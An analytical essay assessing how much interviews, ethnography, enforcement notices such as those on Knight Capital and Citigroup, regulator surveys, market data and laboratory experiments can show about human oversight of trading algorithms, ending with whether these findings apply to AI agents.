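Three of Tyler Capital's directors give the same London address as a fund manager called Tyler Investment Management. Companies House's *TYLER INVESTMENT MANAGEMENT LIMITED* dates the fund manager's formation to August 2020, under a different name, but does not state any link between the two companies. If some of the same people run it, they have moved into a business that usually manages other people's money and so has clients to answer to.

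None of this casts doubt on what happened in 2017. But Min and Borch describe the chief executive and the chief technology officer as instrumental in making the firm emphasise reliability. At least one of them has since left the board, so we can't assume that its staff would still stop trading because they were seeing orders with a slightly longer delay.

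## How many firms took part, and which ones

Larger interview studies by the same group at Copenhagen Business School can help readers judge whether Tyler Capital is typical. *The Stack Inversion* uses 182 interviews, the group's article on machine learning and uncertainty also uses 182, Min and Borch's article uses 189, and Borch's comparison of human-written and machine-learned trading rules uses 213. The articles draw largely on the same interviews, so the number of separate interviews is lower than the combined total of 766.

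### One pool, many articles

Min, Borch and four colleagues held their 189 interviews between September 2017 and December 2020. Hansen (2020), in *The virtue of simplicity*, lists all six as members of AlgoFinance, a project funded by the European Research Council. *Algorithmic Finance*, the project's report in CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, puts the number of interviews at almost 200. The 182 interviews in the uncertainty article date from the same three years. The 213 go back to 2014 because they include interviews from an earlier project, and Lange was one of the interviewers.

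The researchers give each interview a code, and these codes confirm the overlap. Six codes from the uncertainty article also appear, with matching job descriptions, in a list of interviews from the pool of 213. One belongs to the hedge fund developer whose managers refused to let his best model trade.

The exact overlap is harder to work out. If all 189 interviews are among the 213, only 24 can be older, yet Lange alone had reported 82 interviews in 2016. Either the group left out most of hers, or some of the 189 are not among the 213. Later articles don't always use more interviews, since *The Stack Inversion* appeared online in 2024, well after the article with 213, and uses 182. The University of Copenhagen says Borch's new book draws on more than 200 interviews. These are probably the same pool with some additions.

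It is reasonable to use the same interviews to answer several research questions, because interviews with traders are hard to get. According to CORDIS, the project had produced ten journal articles on how algorithms change trading firms by 2021. But a reader who finds the same result in three of these articles could mistake it for confirmation by three separate studies.

One clearing bank could be mistaken for two. Hansen recalls a London conference in spring 2018 where a young risk specialist from a Dutch clearing bank presented a model for detecting anomalies. In Amsterdam that April, the team interviewed the head of risk who said he would phone a client about strange trades. His clearing bank had also built such a model, and it is almost certainly the same bank. A reader of both accounts could easily conclude from this one bank that clearing banks commonly watch their clients this way.

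Souleles's article about TradeCo and the article about Tyler Capital also come from this project. Its team observed work at two trading firms, one in Chicago and one in London, and its publication list on CORDIS includes both articles. Different researchers spent time at each firm, so the accounts are more independent than two articles based on one set of transcripts. But the researchers were colleagues on the same project and probably shared some ideas about what was worth noticing.

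MacKenzie's interviews are a separate set, which has also grown. An early paper drew on interviews with 43 practitioners of high-frequency trading and 44 other people. His 2021 book drew on more than 300 interviews, according to GARP, a professional association for risk managers. The fourteen interviews by Beunza and colleagues are a third set, although all three researchers had written a paper with MacKenzie for the same government project a year earlier.

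Agreement between these pools is much stronger evidence than agreement within one. For example, Lange describes firms that divide up knowledge among their staff, and so do Beunza and colleagues.

### Interviews, people and firms

To assess a claim about how firms supervise their algorithms, readers need to know how many firms the research covered, not just how many interviews it included. The 189 interviews took place at 141 institutions. Only 48 were repeat interviews, so at least 93 institutions supplied just one. Min and Borch concluded that no single employee at Tyler Capital could describe the firm's whole response to an incident, but at most of the other institutions they had only one conversation of about an hour.

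Many of the 141 were not trading firms in the sense that matters here. Min and Borch write that most of the interviews were in firms specialising in algorithmic trading, but they count banks and hedge funds among them as well as proprietary firms. They also interviewed brokers, exchange officials, regulators, technology providers and institutional investors. The pool of 213 comes with a breakdown:

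| Type of institution | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Trading firms | 84 |
| Investment management firms | 29 |
| Data, technology and analytics vendors | 25 |
| Banks | 23 |
| Exchanges and trading venues | 22 |
| Brokerage firms | 9 |
| Regulators | 9 |
| Other | 12 |

Trading firms account for 39% of the interviews. The rest are useful for checking what traders say, but an exchange official can't report from experience how a trading firm staffs its evening shift.

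The 84 interviews cover fewer than 84 firms. The group has published details of 58 interviews from the pool, 21 of them at algorithmic trading firms. Fourteen of those 21 share a code prefix and took place in London on a few dates in 2018 and 2019, with a founder, a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a compliance officer and several engineers. These 14 appear to have taken place at one firm, and the dates and job titles fit Tyler Capital. If so, the 84 interviews cover at most 71 trading firms, and one unusually careful firm supplied at least a sixth of them.

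The group gives 213 as both the number of people and the number of interviews, although these are different counts. One of the London entries is a conversation with three people, and the same two executives appear in two others.

Researchers observed far fewer firms. Lange's five firms, TradeCo and Tyler Capital make at most seven over roughly a decade, and without a list of trading firms, nobody can say what share of the industry that is.

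### Fourteen out of sixty-six

This literature contains hardly any information about firms that refuse to take part. Min and Borch describe their 189 interviews in some detail but do not say how many people turned them down. Beunza and colleagues do give a response rate. They approached over 60 people in the market and 21% agreed, which led to the fourteen interviews. These figures imply that they approached about 66 people.

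Suppose all fourteen had said that a person watches their firm's algorithms. The share among everyone approached could still be anywhere from 21% (14 out of 66) to 100%, depending on what the other 52 would have said if they had agreed to talk. Longer or franker interviews with the fourteen would not narrow that range.

The 52 firms that did not take part probably did not all leave their algorithms unattended, but the reasons for thinking so, such as the money they stood to lose, come from outside the interviews. Only a better response rate would narrow the range for the share of firms that had a person watching. If 53 of the 66 had taken part and all had described a person watching, the true share would be between 80% and 100%.

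The real case is worse than this example, because six of the fourteen could not have answered for a firm that trades with its own algorithms. One ran a trading venue and another worked for a company that provides clearing and connections. The others were a manager of execution services, a broker who did not use computer-based trading, a consultant, and an expert on market structure with a background in journalism. The researchers had deliberately looked for people in different parts of the market, which made sense for a study of its future. The 21% is therefore a response rate for people in and around the market, and we can't use it to work out how many trading firms refused.

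### Who says yes

A low response rate can bias a study of human oversight if the firms that refuse differ from those that agree. They probably do, since a firm that supervises its algorithms badly has an obvious reason not to discuss them with an outside researcher.

Suppose that half of all firms supervise well, and that these are three times as likely to agree to an interview. The share of well-supervised firms in the sample will then be

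(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%

With 66 approaches and fourteen acceptances, that would mean ten or eleven good firms and three or four bad ones. About three quarters of the sample would supervise well, but a researcher who reported that share for the whole industry would be wrong. Interviewing ten times as many firms would still give a share of about 75%, and would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong figure.

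The factor of three is hypothetical, and the real one is unknown. It might be below one for some kinds of interviewee, such as former employees with a grievance. When Beunza and colleagues were interviewing in late 2011, people in the industry felt under attack and misunderstood after the flash crash. Many interviewees asked what the interview was for, and some firms that the researchers regarded as high-frequency traders rejected the label. The interview requests also came from a government project. Firms with excellent controls had good reason to accept, but so did firms with poor controls that wanted to argue against new rules.

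Finding interviewees through introductions probably makes the sample look better than the industry as a whole. A trader who enjoyed an interview is more likely to suggest a friend whose work he admires than one whose algorithm malfunctioned last month. People with many contacts also get suggested more often, and a firm that forbids its staff to attend conferences may never come up.

Conferences are also a biased source, because a firm that had shelved its model after a bad loss would be unlikely to send a speaker. At the London event Hansen sat in on, none of the participants wanted to share trade secrets, only glimpses of models that might make money. People at conferences do sometimes say unflattering things about their own controls, though. When someone asked the speaker from the clearing bank why his team had tested its model so little, he replied that it worked and that he had deadlines.

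A study of existing firms will include too few of the worst failures, because some of the firms that failed will have closed or been bought. One fund manager told Beunza and colleagues that falling profits were leading to shutdowns and acquisitions, because some smaller firms no longer made the half a million pounds a month they needed to cover their costs. Knight Capital's 45 minutes of errant trading in 2012 soon led to its purchase by a competitor, five years before the AlgoFinance interviews began.

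How much this matters depends on why firms disappear. If most of them close because their network links cost too much, the survivors need not be any better at supervision. Researchers can also interview former employees of firms that failed or would never have granted access. A software developer who had left a Chicago high-frequency firm for a technology company told the Copenhagen team that the machine-learning strategies people there had tried to recreate looked random to him, which he might not have said so bluntly while he still worked there.

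Most of the firms in the AlgoFinance interviews were in Chicago, New York, London or Amsterdam, which CORDIS describes as central hubs for algorithmic trading. Firms there answer to American, British or EU regulators, so if they all have a kill switch, that may be because their regulators require one. The interviews can't show what a firm in Mumbai or Shanghai does. The published list of 58 interviews also covers the four cities unevenly, with 37 interviews in London and one in Amsterdam.

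### How much it means to find nothing

Researchers sometimes report that they never came across a certain failure. Suppose that they looked for firms that leave their algorithms running with nobody on duty, and found none. If a share *p* of all firms does this, the chance that *n* firms drawn at random all turn out to be innocent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

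*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The second column of the table shows this limit for five firms, the number Lange visited, and for 14 and 141, the number of interviews in one study above and of institutions in the other. The third column shows the limit if a researcher would learn of the failure at only one in five of the firms that had it, because the others would keep quiet or not know.

| Firms drawn, none found guilty | Highest plausible rate if guilt always shows | Highest plausible rate if it shows one time in five |
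|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | no limit |
| 14 | 19% | 96% |
| 141 | 2% | 11% |

If no unattended algorithms were found at five firms, almost half the industry could still be leaving its algorithms unattended. For 141 institutions the upper limit falls to 2%, but that figure treats every institution as a trading firm. The pool of 213 seems to contain at most 71 trading firms. With 71, the limit is 4% if the practice is always detected where it exists, and about 21% if it is detected one time in five.

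All of these limits are too optimistic because they assume random samples of firms, and none of the samples were random. If the guilty firms are the ones that refuse interviews, a researcher could interview a thousand firms without finding a guilty one.

### The reply from case studies

Many ethnographers would say these calculations are irrelevant, because the purpose of a case study is to explain how something works, not to estimate a percentage.

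The sociologist Mario Small made this argument in "How Many Cases Do I Need?" (2009). He thought researchers who do a few dozen interviews should stop imitating surveys, because their samples will never be representative enough to satisfy a statistician and trying may make the research worse. He suggested treating each interview as a separate case. The researcher develops an explanation from the first interview, chooses the next to test it, and continues until new interviews add nothing.

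A researcher might conclude that a firm halts trading when the exchange's confirmations stop arriving because its software needs them to work out what the firm owns. To test this explanation, the researcher should next look for a firm whose software can work out its positions some other way. If the explanation is right, that firm may be able to keep trading. If it halts just as quickly, there must be another reason, perhaps a rule imposed by the broker. Two firms chosen this way can test the explanation better than fifty chosen at random, most of which might use the same kind of software.

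Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects and planning, argued in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006) that researchers can sometimes generalise from a single well-chosen case. One of his examples is a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers. The clinic picked one workplace that followed all the safety rules, because if workers suffered damage even there, workers in less careful places probably would too.

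Tyler Capital is unusual because it is so careful, which makes it the right place to look for problems that care does not solve, such as losing sight of a running algorithm. But good supervision there is little evidence of good supervision at careless firms.

Small and Flyvbjerg are right about explanations, and the 21% response rate is no objection to a study that only tries to explain how a firm stops an algorithm. But their advice assumes that the researcher can choose the next case, as the clinic could choose its workplace. In this field, the firms mostly decide whether they are studied. A researcher who needs a firm with a different kind of software has to take whichever firm replies, and may wait years for one that would test the explanation. Min and Borch got "rare access" to Tyler Capital, and could hardly have picked a careless firm to compare it with.

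Small's stopping rule also becomes unreliable when interviewees introduce one another. A researcher who hears nothing new after the twentieth interview can't tell from the transcripts whether there is nothing more to learn or whether all twenty people know each other and think alike.

The case-study reply also works only for authors who stick to explanations, and it is hard to write about an industry without saying what most firms do. Min and Borch write that most algorithmic trading firms rely on outside network providers to connect them to exchanges. This is very likely true, and they had interviewed technology providers who would know, but they give no count. They are more careful about testing strategies on past data, which they call standard procedure for the firms they interviewed. Limiting claims to the firms interviewed is also worth doing for human oversight, which firms have more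 reason to exaggerate.

Interviewees are less careful about generalizing. The fund manager who had met a head of trading with no idea of her slippage also said that "most fund managers have no idea about that type of thing". Beunza and colleagues changed "most" to "some" when they reported this, and they note that their method can only find themes common to their interviewees. But they also attribute the ignorance to a split between firms that can afford the best technology and firms that can't. That may be right, but to find out, they would have had to ask several heads of trading on each side of the split what their slippage was, including some who had declined to be interviewed.

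## Evidence that does not depend on a firm's consent

Trading firms can refuse access to sociologists, but they can't turn away regulators or keep their trades out of an exchange's records. Official investigations and market data therefore cover firms that would never have let Lange or Souleles observe them. Laboratory experiments put volunteers in charge of trading robots, so they don't need the participation of trading firms.

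### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that traded for itself and for customers, and accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the details.

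The fault lay in a router, software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 staff installed new code on the router's eight servers to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so when trading opened on 1 August, the missed server started Power Peg. Without a working counter, Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

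People at Knight had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring screen raised no alerts and did not display the limit, so staff had to remember it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate.

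Staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected them from several sources. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

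A firm can truthfully say that someone is watching and still lose $460 million, as Knight did. The SEC's order explains how this happened in more detail than any ethnography of a trading firm gives about a failure, partly because the SEC could demand records that an ethnographer would have to ask for. But the SEC only had to establish that Knight had broken a rule. A sociologist would also have asked who first suggested disconnecting the router and whether anyone objected, and the order includes neither detail.

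Interviews can't reveal a weakness that nobody at the firm knows about. A sociologist who visited Knight a month earlier would probably have heard that the controls were fine. The compliance department had reviewed them with business and technology staff in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the SEC's rule. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate meant to confirm this, after eight senior employees had signed their own. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive's certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. According to the SEC, the chief executive did not notice the error, and all eight employees believed that Knight complied.

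The SEC argues that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. This is very likely true of that accident, but it is easier to choose the right check once the fault is known. Knight had already responded too narrowly to an earlier loss of nearly $7.5 million, when one of its desks kept quoting prices from test data on a Monday morning. The firm fixed that system without asking more broadly whether others might send erroneous orders.

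### 711 warnings at Citigroup

Two British regulators fined Citigroup's London trading company over an error made on 2 May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes that morning almost minute by minute. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, goes back four years in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

A trader wanted to sell shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally displays the basket's value. Because a price feed was down, the software had used a price of minus one, so the field showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

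A pop-up box then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, and the trader overrode the rest, which were soft, with one click. Reading all 711 at one a second would have taken nearly twelve minutes. The most useful warning, at the bottom of the list, should have given the basket's total value but showed only that the value could not be found. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second box that did show the total, which was about $196 billion after the hard blocks had removed the rest.

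A person had approved the trade twice, but the approvals had little value. ESMA prefers that traders retype an order, which at least makes them look at it again. A trader who can dismiss hundreds of warnings at once will probably learn to treat them as a single nuisance.

Supervision failed as well. The desk that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader released the orders. The stand-in desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. Clients were asking it why the market was falling, so it called other trading desks and checked newswires for the cause, although alerts about the cause were already on its own monitoring system. A third team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the stand-in desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything,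 got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader had found the error while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. At 9.07 the risk system showed a fast-growing bet against European shares instead of the expected bet on rising prices. The trader cancelled the orders at 9.10 after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold shares worth $1.4 billion, and the error cost it $48 million.

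Stopping the orders took about three and a half minutes from when the trader looked at the risk system, and nearly fourteen from when the orders began to execute. These times are valuable because researchers have so few like them. Tyler Capital's half hour is not really comparable, because its head of trading had to decide whether anything was wrong enough to justify stopping.

Automatic controls blocked or suspended orders worth about $418 billion, or 94% of the mistaken basket. The algorithm also spread its selling over the whole day, which gave the trader time to notice the error. But people had configured some of the controls badly. Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff had also raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from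 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed that change until after the error.

The earlier incidents in the Prudential Regulation Authority's notice are closer to what an ethnographer would look for. In 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. That November, a trader closed a pop-up that signalled a real software fault, and later explained that traders saw this pop-up frequently. On another desk, traders changed a trading limit about 985 times in roughly a year without the required approval. They did not know they needed it, so they might well have honestly told an interviewer that nobody changed limits without permission.

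### Why the record contains only failures

Enforcement records cannot show how often human oversight fails, or whether it fails more often than automatic controls. Regulators don't publish notices about traders who read the warnings and cancel their orders, so if traders catch 999 out of 1,000 dangerous mistakes, the public may hear only about the one they missed.

Most failures stay out of the record too. Citigroup's pop-up incident of November 2020 caused only a minor loss, and outsiders would probably never have learned of it without the much larger error in 2022. Enforcement cases are also rare. The SEC (2013) described its $12 million settlement with Knight as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The Citigroup fine was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer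 who advised the regulator.

Neither case involved the kind of firm that ethnographers of high-frequency trading have mostly tried to enter. Knight was handling customers' orders, and the Citigroup error began when a person typed into a form. A small proprietary firm might have no such form, and its owners would lose their own money in a similar error. It could also have fewer people to cover for a colleague on leave.

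A firm's consent matters even here, because both firms settled. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and Citigroup received a 30% discount on each fine for settling early. No court tested either account, and the firms and regulators may have argued over the wording. The times and the number of warnings are probably reliable, since they would be easy to check against the firm's logs, but statements about what people understood deserve more caution.

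Facts that favour the firm are the most convincing ones in an enforcement notice, though not in a study of a firm that volunteered, such as Tyler Capital. A regulator justifying a fine has little reason to praise the firm, so there is good reason to believe the FCA when it reports that four of Citigroup's automatic controls worked as designed that morning.

### Asking firms that have not failed

Regulators can also examine firms that have had no public accident. For its 2025 review of ten proprietary trading firms, the FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings. It found that compliance staff at some firms did not understand the controls well. Some inventories of algorithms did not name the people allowed to operate them, and in some cases a few employees had to handle a large volume of alerts about possible market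 abuse.

The published findings do not mention kill switches or how quickly staff can stop an algorithm, and for most of the weaknesses they do not include the number of firms affected. In response to a freedom of information request, the FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations (formal undertakings or confirmations from a firm) with two of the ten firms. If the ten had been a random sample, the share of all such firms needing an attestation could plausibly be from 3% to 56%.

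Relying on self-assessments is risky, since Knight had assessed itself and passed. But firms can be candid when a regulator demands an answer. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority asked firms to assess their trading controls against 11 issues. Citigroup reported weaknesses on all 11 and listed 59 actions to correct them, a less flattering reply than most sociologists have had from a firm.

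Candour did not prevent the error of May 2022, thirteen months later. Nor does full access guarantee a correct judgement. In November 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors examined its electronic execution business and criticised much of what they found, but judged that front-office monitoring of alerts from automatic pre-trade checks was working effectively. In 2022 the electronic execution desk failed to escalate 284 alerts. The auditors may have been right about the desk's usual work, which was watching clients' orders, but on the day of the error it was covering for someone else.

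Better documents may soon come from the Netherlands. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets authority, announced in spring 2026 that it would request validation reports from some investment firms and banks in the third quarter. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026) covers an April report in which the AFM warned that AI-driven trading systems can contribute to market manipulation without explicitly coordinating.

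### Do people still write the rules?

In their Tyler Capital study, Min and Borch write that most trading algorithms still follow rules defined by people. An earlier Dutch report, the AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023), appears to contradict this. It reports that at the high-frequency firms it surveyed, 80% to 100% of the algorithms trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component. This matters for oversight because a supervisor who can read a written rule can make little sense of a thousand numerical weights.

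Timing explains at most part of the difference. Min and Borch's larger set of interviews ended in December 2020 and the AFM investigated in 2022, so firms may have adopted more machine learning by then. But the AFM also writes that firms had been applying it on a large scale for about a decade, and its use can hardly have gone from rare to nearly universal in two years.

The AFM found that whether a firm reports using machine learning can depend on how the question defines that use. A firm might answer "No" if asked whether it used machine learning in trading, but "Yes" if asked whether its algorithms used the output of any machine-learning technique to set a value such as price or volatility.

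One of the AFM's examples is an algorithm that buys a share whenever it predicts that the price will be higher in one second. A programmer wrote the instruction to buy. The prediction might come from a rule of thumb that experienced traders agreed on, or from a model that has learned from past data how to weigh 1,000 inputs. In the second case the AFM calls the algorithm "implicitly" based on machine learning, but someone else could just as reasonably say it follows a rule written by a human.

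People at the surveyed firms had hard-coded the algorithms' actions, such as sending, changing or cancelling an order. None of the firms used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which action to take, although most thought it might become promising. So although machines make the predictions in most of these algorithms, people decide what the algorithms may do with them.

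The samples differ too. The AFM looked only at some Dutch high-frequency firms, warned that they did not represent high-frequency trading in general, and found that these firms used machine learning most heavily in the busiest markets. Min and Borch wrote about algorithmic trading more broadly. Tyler Capital's system devised its own strategies, so the firm's technology may have been as unusual as its caution.

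Hard-coded actions are a form of human oversight, because someone has restricted the algorithm to a few options. But they are a weaker safeguard than they sound. Knight's router sent only ordinary orders, and it caused damage by sending so many. The firms in the Dutch survey also regularly updated the weights in their models, which can alter how an algorithm behaves even if nobody changes the instructions around it.

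Most of the firms were not very concerned that they might be unable to explain their models. They told the AFM that monitoring what an algorithm did was enough. The AFM replied that if an algorithm seems to disrupt the market, somebody has to explain its behaviour to establish whether the trading was legitimate. Firms had little to gain by telling their supervisor they were unconcerned, so they probably meant it.

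The AFM designed its questions with the help of several trading firms, which probably made the terms clearer but also gave those firms some influence over what it asked. Anyone who asks about overrides could run into the same problem the AFM had with the term "machine learning". For example, a trader who never cancels an algorithm's orders but raises its limit twice a day may say that people do not override it.

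### Every trade, but not the people behind it

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the crash of 6 May 2010 using account-level data on trades in the E-mini, the Chicago futures contract, from that day and the three days before. The data covered every account that traded the contract, so no firm could decline to take part.

The crash began when a large investor's algorithm started selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report that Kirilenko and colleagues quote, it was programmed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange then paused trading for only five seconds, after which prices recovered.

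To study the behaviour of fast traders, Kirilenko and colleagues first had to identify them without knowing their business. They looked for accounts that never built up large positions in the three days before the crash and whose holdings kept returning to their usual level. They labelled the most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. The accounts kept their labels on the day of the crash, so a firm stayed in its group even if it behaved strangely that afternoon.

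Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how each group's holdings moved with prices from second to second. While prices were falling, this relationship changed for the Market Makers but not for the High Frequency Traders. Over the four days, the two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the investor wanted to sell.

The data do not show whether anyone at the high-frequency firms intervened. Staff may have watched closely and decided that their algorithms were coping well. Some firms may have switched theirs off while others traded more, leaving the group's overall pattern the same. Kirilenko and colleagues combined the accounts into groups partly because the data were highly confidential. Lange merged five firms into one story for much the same reason, so readers of either study cannot follow any individual firm.

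This also complicates Min and Borch's remark that many firms withdrew during the crash. Firms may have withdrawn mainly from trading individual shares, which the E-mini data do not cover, or the withdrawals may have been concentrated among traders whom Kirilenko and colleagues would call Market Makers. Account-by-account data could help to settle the question. Trading firms could not refuse to be included in Kirilenko and colleagues' study, but the US futures regulator still controlled access to the data. All four researchers had worked for the regulator as employees or contractors, and it reviewed how they presented the results before they released the paper.

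The clearest human decision in the episode was to configure an algorithm to sell without regard to price. Trading records cannot show whether anyone at the investor's office watched the price fall and considered stopping. The hedge fund manager whom Beunza and colleagues interviewed provides a little of this kind of information, but only about one desk at a different firm.

Sometimes an outside event allows a better test of what people add. During the pandemic, the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor for several months and relied wholly on electronic trading. Researchers compared the market with and without floor traders and found that prices were more efficient with them, the Miami Herald reported. The exchange's reasons for closing the floor had nothing to do with how well people were trading, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But the pandemic was disrupting markets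 at the same time. Floor traders also do not spend the day supervising a proprietary firm's algorithms, so the finding that they improve prices is not evidence that a supervisor prevents accidents.

### Students with a stop button

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who gets a trading robot and who is allowed to stop it. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues ran 17 sessions with 137 participants at two Australian universities for *Humans in charge of trading robots* (2024). All but one session had eight people, who traded shares of a single imaginary stock with one another over fifteen periods.

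At the end of each period, the share paid a random dividend that averaged half an experimental dollar. After the last dividend it was worthless. In period *t*, the dividends still to come were therefore worth on average

0.50 × (16 − *t*)

experimental dollars, which is 7.50 at the start and 0.50 at the end. Everyone knew this, yet in such experiments people often pay far more than the dividends can justify. Asparouhova and colleagues measured mispricing by subtracting this value from the price of each trade and averaging the results.

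In four sessions, participants could trade only by hand. In the other thirteen they could also use simple robots. One type kept an order to buy or sell in the market at a price the participant had chosen, and another waited for someone else to offer a good enough price. In seven of these sessions, participants could stop or replace a robot at any time. In the other six they could not stop a robot once it had started, and in three of those six they also paid a penalty if they did not start one in time.

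The researchers expected robots to improve prices, because a person who has to choose a strategy in advance should think harder about it, and they expected the greatest improvement when nobody could stop a robot. Neither expectation held. Bubbles were as large and as frequent in the robot sessions as in the manual ones. In the early periods, robot sessions also had more sudden crashes and surges, and a wider gap between the best prices to buy and sell. Robots took part in two thirds to four fifths of all trades.

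On average, people who used robots earned no more than those who did not, but those who combined a robot with trading by hand earned more. Their intervention may not be the reason, because participants chose whether to combine the two, and the better traders may have been more likely to do so. Total earnings were also fixed apart from the luck of the dividends, so the group would have been no richer if every participant had learned to intervene skilfully.

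The comparison between robots and manual trading also has a weakness, because no manual session shared both a place and a year with a robot session. All four manual sessions took place at Monash University in 2017, when the robot sessions were at the University of Melbourne. Monash had no robot sessions until 2022. Asparouhova and colleagues ran few manual sessions because earlier experiments had already established what happens in them, which is reasonable for the bubbles but less reassuring for smaller differences. The eight people in a session also affect one another's trades, so each of the two versions without a stop button provides only three independent markets.

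For human oversight, the main limitation is that the robots worked properly. A participant might want to stop one because its price was no longer sensible, but never had to recognise a fault like the one at Knight. Even participants who could not stop their robot could cancel its orders and trade against it by hand. The stakes were also low. Participants in the robot sessions took home between 40 and 80 Australian dollars, and nobody could lose their job over a bad decision.

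The experiment has an advantage over market data because the researchers could see every robot that anyone started. In a real market, a robot waiting for a good price may never trade, and it would then leave no trace in public records of quotes and trades. About 40% of the robots in the experiment waited for a good price, far more than studies of real markets had suggested.

Results like these can depend heavily on how the researchers design the market. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review for the British government, describes newer experiments in which orders arrive gradually instead of all at once. They suggested that robots may have beaten people in earlier research because of the artificial set-up. In *For Better or For Worse*, Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues (2022) let people in six sessions choose between manual trading, robots and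 both, mainly to test economic theory. *Trading Emotions in Day Trading* (2025) reports that trading robots reduce some emotional biases but do little about loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. Loss aversion could matter for supervision if it makes people slow to stop an algorithm that is losing money.

In a more direct test, researchers would secretly introduce a fault into half of the robots and time how long their owners took to stop them. They could show some participants 711 warnings in one box and others a single line with the total value of the order, and repeat the test with professional traders and larger payments. This would measure whether a better warning helps people stop a mistake, which neither an interview nor an enforcement notice can do, though it would not reproduce the pressure of losing $10 million a minute.

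### Six kinds of evidence and five kinds of claim

The ratings in the table reflect what each kind of evidence can establish about human oversight of trading algorithms, so an excellent source on trading can still get a low rating.

| Evidence | Existence | Mechanism | Prevalence | Effectiveness | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Good for policies, weaker for conduct | Good for reasons, weaker for the order of events | Weak, because firms and people volunteer | Weak, mostly opinion | Suggests what to look for elsewhere |
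| Observation | Strong for anything that happens during the visit | Strong if the visit includes an incident | Very weak, with so few firms | Weak, with nothing to compare | Suggests what to look for elsewhere |
| Enforcement records | Strong for failures | Strong for systems and timing, weaker for what people thought | None, because successes go unrecorded | Shows that a control failed once, not how often it works | Supplies faults to test for elsewhere |
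| Regulators' surveys and reviews | Good for written controls | Usually weak | Potentially the best, if the sample is fair and the questions are clear | Weak, mostly supervisors' judgement | Weak, unless regulators ask the same questions in both settings |
| Market data | Weak, because people leave few traces | Weak for human decisions | Very weak for supervision, even with every trade | Possible for automatic pauses, difficult for human intervention | Weak |
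| Laboratory experiments | Strong, but only for behaviour in the laboratory | Good, because researchers can change one thing at a time | None | Strongest, but with volunteers and small stakes | Testable by repeating the experiment in the new setting |

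## Whether findings about traders carry over to AI agents

Writers were comparing trading algorithms with more dangerous machines before AI agents came into wide use. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, treated the flash crash and Knight Capital as warnings. He feared that weapons on opposing sides could react to each other faster than commanders could follow, and start a "flash war". He also saw a limit to the comparison, since nobody can pause a war for both sides the way an exchange can pause trading for everyone.

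The same year, Matthijs Maas's *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* applied the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents to AI. Perrow thought serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Neither writer needed ethnography, because the public record of accidents is enough to show that they can happen.

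*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) treats the flash crash as a forerunner of what could happen when many AI agents learn to trade from the same public data. It cites Kirilenko and colleagues as showing that "intermediaries" did not change their behaviour as prices fell, but Kirilenko and colleagues found this only for the group they called High Frequency Traders.

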